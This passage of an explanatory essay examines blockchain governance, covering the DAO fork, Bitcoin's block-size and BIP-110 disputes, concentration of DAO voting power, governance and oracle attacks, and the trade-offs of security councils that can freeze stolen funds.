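On 17 June 2016 the attacker drained about 3.6 million ether this way, almost a third of the fund. New Public's *The Blockchain Con Men* values the stolen ether at $55 million. It went into a new fund whose code, the same as the original's, locked it for 27 days. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach, while others argued about what to do before the lock expired.

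Opponents of intervention held that "code is law". The DAO's published terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it, and the code had paid out as written. Opponents also argued that if developers could undo this transaction because they disapproved of it, a court or government could ask them to undo others. Supporters replied that members had agreed to invest in a fund, but not knowingly to the flaw, and that users of a network may change its rules.

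The developers first planned a soft fork to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it when researchers found that it would let attackers swamp the network. That left a hard fork. According to New Public, informal polls leaned against it. On Carbonvote, a website that weighted votes by how much ether each voter held, 87% of the vote was in favour, but only about 5.5% of all ether took part, so the holders of less than 5% of the currency had voted for the change. A single address supplied about a quarter of the yes votes.

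The team behind Geth, the most widely used Ethereum program, let node operators choose either side and used Carbonvote to set the default, so anyone who installed the update without changing a setting supported the fork. The fork took effect on 20 July and moved the fund's ether to a contract from which token holders could reclaim their money. Ferreira writes in *The Myths of Blockchain Governance* that it "effectively rewrote history", although the attacker's transactions are still in Ethereum's record. The fork cancelled their effect by adding a one-off exception to the rules.

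Developers did not always follow such votes. Ferreira describes ProgPoW, a later proposal to change Ethereum's mining algorithm. It won 93% support in a community vote, but the developers shelved it after opposition from the people behind financial applications and hints of disapproval from Buterin.

Most miners and exchanges accepted the 2016 fork. A minority continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the stolen ether. Everyone who held ether before the split now had coins on both chains, so nobody lost their savings by refusing the fork. But those who refused were left with a much weaker network, which suffered four majority attacks in 2019 and 2020.

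### The block-size dispute

Bitcoin's dispute of 2015 to 2017 began over a limit of one megabyte per block. Nakamoto had added the limit in 2010, and it allowed only a few payments a second. Larger blocks would make payments cheaper but full nodes more expensive to run, so fewer people could check the record for themselves.

In August 2015 Gavin Andresen, whom Nakamoto had left in charge of the software, and Mike Hearn released Bitcoin XT, a rival to Core that would accept larger blocks if enough miners signalled support. The investor Fred Wilson predicted in AVC's *The Bitcoin XT Fork* that miners would "ultimately decide" the matter. Too few miners ever signalled support for XT. In May 2016 Core's other maintainers took away Andresen's ability to change its code after he vouched for Craig Wright, an Australian who falsely claimed to be Nakamoto. The maintainers said they feared someone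 had hacked Andresen's accounts.

Core's developers preferred SegWit, a soft fork that made some room in blocks by counting signatures at less than their full size. It needed the support of 95% of blocks, but support stalled at around a third. In May 2017 more than 50 companies, together with pools that had over 80% of the mining power, agreed on a compromise called SegWit2x, which would adopt SegWit first and then double the block size limit through a hard fork. Some users installed software that would reject any block not signalling for SegWit from 1 August. Miners adopted SegWit before that deadline, so the effect of rejecting those blocks was never tested. Those who wanted much larger blocks split off on 1 August as Bitcoin Cash.

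Morris (2017) reported in October that F2Pool, a large mining pool, and the exchange BitMEX had withdrawn their support for the hard fork, the second half of the compromise. The organisers cancelled it in November. Traders who still wanted larger blocks turned to Bitcoin Cash. *Bitcoin Is in Wild Upheaval After The Cancellation of the Segwit2x Fork* reports that its price rose by nearly 130% in two days while bitcoin's fell by about 15% (Morris, 2017).

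Wilson's prediction did not hold for SegWit2x, because agreement among most miners was not enough to change Bitcoin. It is less clear who defeated them. Ferreira credits the political influence of Core's developers, who opposed the increase, while Bitcoin users often describe it as a victory of ordinary node operators over big companies. Both accounts can be right, since people could refuse SegWit2x just by continuing to run Core. The episode shows that miners and companies cannot easily impose a hard fork against the developers' advice, but not whether users can resist the developers.

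### Core against Knots

Bitcoin transactions can include a note in a field called OP_RETURN. By default, nodes running Bitcoin Core relayed only transactions whose notes fit within 83 bytes, until version 30 raised the limit to 100,000 bytes in October 2025. The change affected only which transactions a node relays before they are in a block, not which blocks are valid. Users could restore the old setting.

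Bitcoin Core's developers argued that miners were including such data anyway. They said that if nodes refuse to relay a transaction that miners want, its sender will deliver it to miners directly, which favours large miners. Opponents answered that images and other files burden everyone who runs a node, compete with payments for space, and might include illegal material that every operator would have to store. Many switched to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative program maintained by Luke Dashjr. Knots reached about 17% of nodes, compared with 77% for Core, according to Fidelity figures reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Face AI Squeeze as Hash Rate Flattens* (2026).

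Switching took these users almost no effort but achieved little. Their nodes could refuse to relay a file but still had to store it once a miner put it in a valid block. Jameson Lopp, a security specialist and outspoken opponent of the campaign, notes in *BIP-110 Post Mortem* that a few well-connected nodes with looser settings are enough to get a transaction around all the others.

The objectors therefore proposed BIP-110, a soft fork that would change the rules for valid blocks to restrict data for about a year. It needed the support of 55% of blocks. If it had not passed by early August 2026, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal support. Its advocates cited the 2017 deadline and expected miners to give way at the last moment, because losing a block reward would cost them far more than they would earn in fees from storing data. In the final period, 51 of 2,016 blocks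 (2.53%) signalled support, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reported that all 51 came from Ocean, a small pool where Dashjr was chief technology officer.

The split came on 8 August. The developer b10c (2026) logged the first block without the signal at 19:36 UTC and a rival block with it 36 minutes later, in *BIP-110 monitoring stream*. The BIP-110 side found one more block that evening. By 11 August the main chain was more than 400 blocks ahead. The difficulty had not yet adjusted, so the minority had to solve puzzles set for the whole network. Dashjr put the minority's share of the earlier mining power at about 0.15% in *Draft BIP*. At that share, the next adjustment would have taken 25 years.

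The Defiant found that two days after the split, 3,125 of 27,046 reachable nodes were stuck at the end of the stalled chain, receiving no new transactions. Ocean promised to refund about 0.3 bitcoin to miners whose machines it had directed to the wrong chain without their knowledge. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (Faridi, 2026) pointed to the lack of replay protection as a further danger. A payment signed for one chain could also be valid on the other, so an owner who meant to spend coins on only one chain might spend them on both.

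The two sides disagreed about which of them had left. On the developers' mailing list, Mark Erhardt, known as Murch, wrote that the network had rejected the soft fork. Tonoski (2026), in *BIP 110*, replied that the soft fork had activated exactly as specified and that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing it. Dashjr calls the majority chain "Spamcoin" and its blocks invalid. Nodes can't resolve this dispute, because those running the BIP-110 rules correctly find that the majority chain broke them, while those running Core correctly find that chain valid. People decide which chain deserves the name Bitcoin, and exchanges and merchants overwhelmingly stayed with the majority.

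Dashjr and some supporters have since adopted a hard fork with a new mining algorithm that makes existing Bitcoin machines useless. Dashjr argues that the chain could not wait for miners to return, and that any who did could overwhelm it at any time. Dashjr also objects to the old algorithm because a shortcut called ASICBoost lets specialised machines skip part of the work it is meant to require. To restart the chain, the new software made the first block about four million times easier to find. The main chain never adopted the limits on data.

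### Do developers owe users a duty?

The law professor Angela Walch argued in *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) that the leading developers of public blockchains act as fiduciaries, as trustees and company directors do. A fiduciary has discretion over something that matters greatly to other people, who cannot easily supervise its use, and in return the law requires care and loyalty. In Walch's view, developers hold this kind of power when they choose which changes to make and how to respond to a crisis, and calling the network "decentralised" shields them from accountability. The DAO raises the question of loyalty, because Buterin was both a curator of the fund and the most influential person in the debate over whether to rescue it.

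Critics object that many developers are volunteers, who might leave if users could sue them. It is also unclear what loyalty would require when users want opposite things, as Ethereum's did in 2016. The question came close to a trial in England. Tulip Trading, a company belonging to Craig Wright, said that hackers had left it without the keys to about 111,000 bitcoins and that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to write code returning the coins. The Court of Appeal decided in February 2023 that the claim was at least arguable. Tulip dropped it in 2024, after another court found that Wright was not Nakamoto, so no judge has ruled on whether the duty exists.

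The developers reply that they hold no such power. Bitcoin Core maintains that its contributors cannot mandate anything and that the freedom to run any software is the main safeguard against coercion. That account fits SegWit2x well. Users had months of warning and could refuse the change by doing nothing, and the proposal failed.

Users' freedom to reject changes gave them little say in these emergencies. They could refuse the September 2018 correction, but the description they were given left out the inflation bug, the more serious half of the problem. In 2013, people who had installed version 0.8 made no decision, because their nodes switched chains automatically after the two pools had moved. The developers needed a few operators to cooperate that night, and nobody else's consent. A duty of care would fit these cases fairly well. It would not have required the developers to publish the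 inflation bug at once, since a careful person might also have kept it secret, but it would have given users some recourse if the developers had warned their friends or sold coins before telling the public.

In the slower disputes, users could refuse, and what they lost by refusing depended on how many others joined them. Ethereum Classic survived with a fraction of the mining power, while BIP-110's chain stopped within hours. The side backed by the established developers won each time, which could mean that users defer to them. Lopp instead attributes the outcomes to the wealth and businesses behind each side. Three disputes are too few to tell the two explanations apart, especially since exchanges and large holders may themselves follow the developers' advice.

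Leaving one group of developers means relying on another. Lopp reports that two weeks before the August split, reviewers found that the BIP-110 software enforced an eighth rule that was not in its specification. Anyone could have read the code, but most people who installed it to escape Core's decisions were depending on a smaller team with fewer reviewers.

Ferreira argues that network effects make it harder for users to leave by forking, since a currency is worth little to someone whose trading partners have stayed on the original chain. The problem has grown as companies have issued tokens whose value depends on the companies' promises. When Ethereum gave up mining in September 2022, some miners kept a version of the old chain running. The issuers of the two largest dollar stablecoins, tokens meant to be worth one dollar each, had already announced that they would support only the new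 chain. The miners' fork copied all of those tokens, but nobody would exchange the copies for dollars.

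## Can votes and emergency keys replace trusted managers?

Disputes over the rules of Bitcoin or Ethereum come up every few years, but the applications that run on such networks need decisions far more often. A lending market, for example, holds deposits in smart contracts and lends them to people who put up other coins as security. Somebody has to choose which coins to accept, set interest rates and spend the market's earnings. Managers make these decisions at a bank, but many applications leave them to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which holders of a special token vote on proposals and smart contracts carry out the result. An early example was The DAO, a fund that became well known in 2016 when a theft from it led Ethereum to split.

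### How token holders change a contract

The code of an Ethereum contract normally can't be changed after it is published, even to fix mistakes. To allow repairs, developers often split an application into two contracts. The first holds the assets and looks up its rules in the second, and an upgrade points the first to a new contract with different rules. Whoever controls that pointer can change the rules for all the assets, and could add one that sends everything to a single address. A user who has read the code therefore also needs to know who can replace it.

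In a typical DAO, anyone with enough tokens can submit a proposal containing the instructions that the contracts will carry out if it passes. The software records each holder's token balance, and voting stays open for several days. Votes are usually counted by token rather than by account, because one person could open many accounts for free. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and enough votes come in to meet a minimum, called the quorum. Holders who don't want to follow every proposal can assign their votes to a delegate while keeping their tokens. An approved proposal often goes into a timelock, a contract that delays its execution, commonly for a few days.

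Because this takes too long in an emergency, many DAOs also have a security council. Its members hold the keys to a multisignature wallet, which executes a transaction only when a set number of them sign. Depending on the design, the council can pause a contract, cancel an approved proposal or install new code immediately.

### Who votes

In 2021 economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, called decentralisation in this kind of finance an illusion. Sirio Aramonte, Wenqian Huang and Andreas Schrimpf argued that no contract can cover every future event, so some people must have the power to decide what the code leaves open. Those people form a centre even if the developers deny having one. The economists also expected power to concentrate among large coin holders.

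Advocates expect blockchains to spread power. Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, argue that communities can use blockchains to govern themselves without a central authority, with less corruption than a centralised system and about the same efficiency.

So far the measurements support the economists. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Fritsch and colleagues, which found that in most DAOs three wallets held more than half of the voting power used. In 2023 Feichtinger and others reported a similar concentration across 21 DAOs. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, in which voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

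*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, from a snapshot of 54 DAOs in October 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 98%. Recent proposals drew votes from a median of 4.3% of all tokens, so just over 2% would have been a majority. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where this could be calculated, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than all delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until holders delegated more.

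These figures are for wallet addresses, and one person may control several, so the true concentration could be higher. A delegate who meets the quorum alone can still lose the vote. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only outside the blockchain.

Low turnout results partly from the voting rules. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 large DAOs on Ethereum, 36 of which require holders to register their tokens before voting. On average, holders had registered 21% of the tokens in circulation. In 14 of those 36 DAOs, services such as exchanges and lending markets held more tokens than holders had registered to vote. Owners who deposit tokens with these services usually lose their votes. The services could in principle vote in their place, and in 2022 Binance registered its customers' Uniswap tokens. It withdrew after protests and said it had made a mistake.

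Some DAOs count only tokens their owners have locked up, in some cases for as long as four years, so nobody can buy votes for a day and then sell them. Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO that does this. But many owners dislike the lock, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary that locks them, passes on the income and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, had 53% of the voting power in Curve, a large exchange run by smart contracts.

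"Illusion" is still too strong a word, because anyone can look up the largest delegates, their votes and the changes awaiting execution. Bank customers cannot monitor a bank's board this way. However, this transparency does not give anyone else a share of the power.

### Three votes that went wrong

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin and gave its depositors votes in proportion to their deposits. A proposal could skip the normal voting period if it was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes. In April 2022 an attacker reached two thirds by depositing money from a flash loan, a loan that the borrower takes out and repays in a single transaction. The lender needs no collateral because the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, if the borrower fails to repay.

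Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes how the attack began, and the other sources agree on how it ended:

1. On 16 April the attacker deposited enough of Beanstalk's tokens to submit two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief fund. The other would hand Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. On 17 April, within one transaction, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, converted it into assets that Beanstalk accepted, deposited them, obtained two thirds of the votes, executed the second proposal and repaid the loan.

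Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, put the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk's leaders admitted they had not protected the vote count against flash loans, according to The Paypers. The usual protection is to count the tokens each voter held in an earlier block, since a flash loan lasts only one transaction. A delay after the vote would also have helped, because users had no time to withdraw once the harmful proposal had the votes. They had a day to study the proposals beforehand, but the harmful one did not look hostile.

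The auditor Omniscia had checked Beanstalk's code before the attack. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the code in use differed from the version it had examined, and that the developers disputed this.

At Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from, voters approved the harmful proposal themselves. In May 2023 an attacker copied an earlier proposal that voters had accepted and added a function that let its contract delete itself. After the vote, the attacker deleted the contract and put different code at the same address. The voters had in effect approved the address, so Tornado Cash ran the new code, which let the attacker withdraw the tokens that carried votes and take control of the DAO.

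Any voter could have found the extra function by comparing the new code with the old. Apparently too few did, or too few understood what they saw, because the description looked familiar. In 2024 Ethereum restricted contracts' ability to delete themselves, which blocks this method of attack, but voters still have to check that a proposal's code matches its description.

In July 2024, a group led by a large token holder known as Humpy asked Compound, a large lending market, for 499,000 Compound tokens, worth about $24 million, to invest in a product the group ran. Two earlier requests had failed, but this one passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with the support of holders of less than 7% of all Compound tokens. The vote involved no trick in the code. Critics called it an attack on the treasury, while supporters replied that they had followed the rules and won. The delay between the vote and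 the payment gave the two sides time to negotiate, and Humpy agreed to cancel the payment in return for a plan to share some of the market's income with token holders.

Attackers had gathered large numbers of tokens in 14 of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected, and had exploited flaws in code in nine. But audits dealt almost entirely with code. One of the smaller cases shows how hard it is to stop an attacker who buys votes. In November 2023 an attacker bought enough tokens of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned project, to outvote its remaining members. Their only defence was a proposal, already open for voting, to lock the project's assets away from everyone forever. Backed by that threat, they paid the attacker about $10,000 to give up. The DAO then voted to put the assets under a multisignature wallet held by former contributors.

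### The Drift theft

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had given sweeping powers to a five-person security council. On 1 April 2026, thieves used those powers to steal from the platform. The security firm BlockSec (2026) estimated the loss at about $285 million, and later reports put it at $295 million.

According to Four Pillars, the thieves misled two of Drift's council members about what they were signing, and did not break Drift's code or steal a key. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within a couple of minutes, but these used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signature valid until somebody uses it. The thieves could therefore collect the two signatures separately and save them. They then used both to make themselves Drift's administrator in under a minute. BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature* identifies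 the council's own rules as the weakness. Any two of the five members could act with no delay, so the other three had no chance to object.

The theft thus depended on the administrators' keys, even though their rightful owners had used them. The signatures were genuine, so they passed every check on the blockchain. People usually decide whether to sign based on what a screen shows them, and they may be unable to read the underlying transaction. Ordinary voters have the same problem. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a popular voting website, turned votes against proposals into votes in favour, and nobody noticed.

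In October, *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million* (Stone, 2026) reported that Drift's customers were getting about one cent on the dollar and that the security firm Mandiant had linked the theft to a North Korean group. Solana's developers have proposed removing durable nonces in 2027, according to *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026). Exchanges and other custodians would then need another way to sign transactions on computers they keep offline for safety.

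### Taking money back from thieves

In other cases people with special powers have helped victims. In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui uses proof of stake, and its validators, who write the blocks, froze about $160 million of the money by refusing to process transactions from the thief's addresses. Holders of roughly 90% of the locked coins then approved a software change that moved the frozen money out of the thief's accounts without the thief's signature. The freeze worked because enough validators could coordinate within hours, and they could use the same power to block a dissident's payments.

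Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, gives such powers to a council of twelve. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, after a $292 million theft from an application called Kelp DAO, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Nine members approved the freeze, and ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* quotes a statement that they had acted with input from law enforcement. The council moved the ether to a wallet that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could open.

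The victims still had to wait, because on 1 May a US court barred the DAO from moving the money, Unchained reports. Families with court judgments of more than $877 million against North Korea argued that the ether belonged to that country because its agents had stolen it. Opponents of Ethereum's 2016 fork had feared orders of this kind, and this one came within two weeks of the freeze.

On 30 October, after a theft from Binance, the council acted again and took 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, from an address linked to the thief. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, put their value at $30 million. Arbitrum accepts some instructions through a contract on Ethereum. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, the council briefly replaced that contract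 with one that could send transfers from that address without a signature. A Bitcoin node would reject such a payment no matter who ordered it, but Arbitrum's nodes accepted it because the council can change the contract they take instructions from.

In early December, Arbitrum's token holders were voting on whether to give the money to Binance. The proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour and had passed its quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The votes in favour represented about 1.6% of all ARB. The thief had held enough ARB for about half the quorum until the council took it.

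Few people would object to either recovery. But the contracts have no way to identify a thief's address, so people who hold keys that can rescue users can also use them to rob or censor users. Arbitrum's users rely on at least four of the twelve members to refuse an improper order, including one from a government. If the members give up the power, they will be unable to stop the next thief from getting away with the money. Stablecoin issuers face the same choice because they can freeze their own tokens.

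### Limiting what a key can do

Designers can reduce the danger by giving different powers to different keys. A key that can only pause a contract is much less useful to a thief than one that can install new code. In November 2023, after a flaw was found in the lending market Aave, its emergency key holders paused the affected parts, and token holders then voted on how to restore them. A pause still locks up honest users' money, so it should end automatically unless a vote extends it.

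For code changes, a delay is the better protection. If an upgrade has to wait a week, users can read the new code and withdraw before it takes effect, so they depend less on the good intentions of voters and administrators. They still need someone competent to read it and warn the others, and withdrawals have to stay open. Madhwal and colleagues add that somebody needs the power to cancel a harmful change during the wait. If the thieves at Drift had faced even a one-day delay, the three members who had signed nothing might have stopped them.

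Delays also hold up repairs. In September 2021, an upgrade that Compound's voters had approved began paying out too many tokens, and the error continued while the fix went through the same voting process. A council that had to wait a week could not have frozen the money stolen from Kelp DAO, because the thief would have moved it long before then. Any DAO that wants to recover stolen funds has to let somebody act without much warning.

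For those powers, a higher number of required signatures helps, at a price. Suppose each council member has a 10% chance of falling for a trick, and separately a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency:

| Signatures required | Chance that enough members fall for the trick | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5, as at Drift | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 9 of 12, as at Arbitrum | 1 in 6 million | 2.6% |

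The calculation assumes that members make mistakes independently, which makes the larger council look safer than it is. Twelve people who use the same signing software and receive the same convincing message may well all make the same mistake. They can lower that risk by using different devices and having someone outside the group decode each transaction before they sign.

If a council publishes its members' names, users can check that its twelve keys do not all belong to one company, and each member has a reputation to lose. Thieves also learn whom to deceive, and courts learn whom they can order to act. Anonymous members are harder to pressure, but users cannot tell whether one person holds all twelve keys.

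## How does a blockchain learn what is true outside it?

Careful voters and honest key holders cannot protect a contract that acts on false information. A lending market needs the current value of its borrowers' collateral, and a betting site needs the result of an election. Contracts get this information from an oracle, a service that sends it in from outside the blockchain.

The nodes that run a drought-insurance contract can check that a weather service signed a report and that a block contains it, but not whether the report is true. If the service reports a drought in a wet summer, the nodes hold the same data as they would in a dry one. Because a program gives the same result for the same data, no contract can pay in the dry summer and refuse in the wet one. Adding a second weather service helps only if that service would have reported the rain.

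Programmers call this the oracle problem. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) separates two ways an oracle can fail: the source can be wrong, or somebody can alter or withhold the data on its way to the contract.

### Correct records of false claims

In 2018 Verisart, a service that records the origin of artworks on the Bitcoin blockchain, issued the British programmer Terence Eden a certificate stating that he had created the Mona Lisa. The record accurately showed when he had made the claim, and nobody could alter it afterwards. Eden did this as a demonstration and deceived no one.

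Sellers of physical goods have a stronger motive to make false entries. Caldarelli studied a dairy in northern Italy that wanted to protect its Asiago cheese from counterfeiters. A consultant enters the origin of the cheese on a blockchain, and customers read the entry by scanning a QR code on the product. Because the dairy supplies the data about its cheese, the project covers only products whose origin an independent certification body has confirmed. The blockchain guarantees only that nobody has changed the entry since the consultant made it, so customers still have to trust the certifier, the consultant and the dairy.

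The link between the entry and the cheese is also weak. A counterfeiter could copy a genuine QR code onto another cheese, and a customer who scanned it would see the record for the genuine one. Caldarelli describes these as ways the system could fail and reports no actual fraud at the dairy.

### One reporter or several

The simplest oracle is a single company that signs prices. Its users depend on the honesty of the company and of anyone who can get into its computers. In July 2026 an attacker broke into the systems that supplied prices to Ostium, a trading platform on Arbitrum, and made false price reports pass as valid. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker quickly opened and closed large positions at those prices, taking $23.75 million from the fund that backs the platform's trades.

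In early December an attacker forged a price update for Hydration, a blockchain with its own lending market. The update appeared to come from Wormhole, a network that carries messages between blockchains, and led Hydration's software to value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed against it and took about 1,421 ether, according to the critic Molly White in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. Hydration's operators then paused the network.

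Many lending markets instead use the median of several independent reports, which is the middle one when software sorts them by size. Suppose seven reporters would honestly give prices of $97, $98, $99, $100, $101, $102 and $103. Some of them lie and report $1 million. In the worst case, the liars are those who would have given the lowest prices:

| Reporters who lie | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
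| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $101 | $142,943 |
| 3 | $103 | $428,629 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | $571,472 |

One false report can move an average price by any amount, but a median of 2*f* + 1 reports stays within the range of the honest ones as long as no more than *f* reporters lie. With seven reporters, for example, three liars can't push the median above the highest honest report, but four can set it to any price. Users therefore have to trust that most reporters are honest, much as Bitcoin's users trust that most mining power is.

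They also have to trust that the reporters do not share a source or a mistake. Chainlink, the largest network of paid reporters, publishes medians of this kind. When the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022, Chainlink's price for it stopped at a built-in minimum of about ten cents while the market price kept falling. People bought LUNA for far less, deposited it at the outdated price with Venus, a lending market, and borrowed against it. Venus lost about $11 million on the loans, even though no reporter had lied. A limit on implausible prices might have stopped the forged update at Hydration, but here it blocked accurate prices during a real crash.

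### Averaging a price over time

A lending market can do without reporters if it reads prices from an exchange on its own blockchain. Many such exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula. Suppose a pool contains $1 million and 1 million tokens, so a token costs $1. Suppose also that every trade must keep the product of the two amounts constant. Someone who pays in $414,000 receives 293,000 tokens. The pool then has $1.414 million and 707,000 tokens, so the price has doubled to $2.

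An attacker with a flash loan can double the price, borrow against the overvalued tokens and reverse the trade within one transaction, paying little more than fees. Lending markets usually defend against this by averaging the price over time. If the market averages over 150 Ethereum blocks, or half an hour, a doubled price in one block raises the average by less than 1%. To double the average with a single block, the attacker would have to push the price from $1 to $151, which takes about $11.3 million. That money would sit in the pool until the next block, when anyone could take it by selling tokens to the pool at the inflated price.

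This protection depends on other traders being there to sell, and it weakens if one party writes two blocks in a row and can undo the trade before anyone else can respond. In April 2022 an attacker drove up the price of INV, the token of the lending market Inverse Finance, in a pool that held little money. Inverse averaged the price over so short a period that the distorted price dominated the average in the next block, and the attacker borrowed about $15.6 million. Longer averages are safer against such attacks but slower to reflect a real fall in price, as when LUNA crashed.

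### An accurate price in a manipulated market

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on Solana, lost more than $100 million in October 2022 even though its oracles worked. Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, opened two accounts with $5 million in each. One account sold futures on 483 million MNGO, Mango's own token, to the other at about 4 cents each. Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the exchanges where Mango's oracles got their prices. Few people traded the token, so a few million dollars was enough to drive its price to a peak of about 91 cents.

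At that price, the account that had bought the futures showed a profit of about $420 million (483 million × $0.87). The selling account had lost as much on paper, but Eisenberg had put only $5 million into it. Mango's software counted the profit as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of other customers' assets against it. MNGO then crashed and the collateral became nearly worthless.

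The oracles had correctly reported what people were paying for MNGO. Seven honest reporters would have given the same price, because Eisenberg had changed the market they were all watching. The lender needed to know how much it would get for selling all the collateral, which a recent price can't show for a thinly traded token. A limit on lending against such tokens would have reduced the loss, but somebody has to set it. The same method still works where the limits are too loose. White reports in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* that someone took about $8.7 million from the lending market Moonwell in 2026 by driving up the price of MAMO, a little-traded token.

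Eisenberg returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's DAO, according to the analytics firm TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He argued that he had only used the platform as its designers built it, but a New York jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the first two convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not tied the trading closely enough to New York and had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement. Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg implied the collateral was valuable when he pressed a button marked "borrow". The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value automatically and that Mango had no terms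 of service requiring anyone to repay, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

The ruling did not settle whether driving up MNGO was illegal, because the court overturned the manipulation conviction over where prosecutors had brought the case. The law firm WeirFoulds argues the decision did not endorse "code is law". The court also judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's code allowed, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025).

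Still, on this reading of the law, lenders who rely on software lose some of the protection that a bank has. A borrower who exaggerates the value of collateral to a loan officer has made a false statement, but someone who changes the market price just before a program reads it may not have stated anything.

### Letting token holders decide what happened

Many facts have no market price. On the betting site Polymarket, users buy shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so somebody has to decide whether the event happened. For most of its questions in 2025, Polymarket used UMA, an "optimistic" oracle. Anyone could propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenged the answer within about two hours, it stood. A challenger also had to post a bond, and the winner received part of the loser's bond. After repeated challenges, holders of the UMA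 token voted on the answer.

Relying on an unchallenged answer requires trusting only that one honest person is watching, has the money for a bond and expects to win the vote. The voters, who matter more, vote secretly, with votes in proportion to the tokens they have locked up. The software then moves a small part of the minority's tokens to the majority, so a voter earns more by predicting the other votes than by being right. If everyone expects the others to answer truthfully, the truthful answer is also the one that earns more, but the software cannot check whether the majority is right.

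On 25 March 2025 UMA's voters answered yes to the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?", on which Polymarket users had traded about $7 million. The two governments had not reached an agreement. They signed one on 30 April. One holder reportedly used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance but refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

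The large holder's quarter of the votes was not enough to win alone. Some traders suspected the holder had bet on the outcome, while others thought voters had followed the expected majority to avoid the penalty. Public records show how an account voted, but not why or which other accounts its owner controls.

The largest dispute of that year was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Users traded around $240 million on the question. On 24 June, Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Challengers disputed answers of "yes", and UMA's voters decided on "no" in July. Polymarket had advised that there was no consensus among credible news reports.

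A court might also have found the suit question hard, because everyone had seen the photographs and the dispute was about a word. But a judge with a bet on the case would have to withdraw, while UMA's voters could bet on the questions they decided. All the UMA tokens in circulation were worth roughly $100 million, less than half the sum traded on the suit. That comparison exaggerates the danger, since trading volume counts a dollar again each time it changes hands, but the problem is the one Budish identified in mining, that the defence has to grow with the amount an attacker could gain. In August 2025 UMA restricted proposals for Polymarket to a list of experienced addresses. This can reduce careless answers, but UMA's voters still decide disputes.

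### Bridges

A bridge is an oracle that reports on another blockchain. Suppose Alice wants to use ether on a cheaper network. She sends it to a contract on Ethereum, which locks it. The bridge reports this to a contract on the other network, which issues a matching token to her. To get her ether back, she destroys the token, and the bridge reports that to Ethereum. If somebody forges this last report, the contract on Ethereum releases ether that backs other people's tokens.

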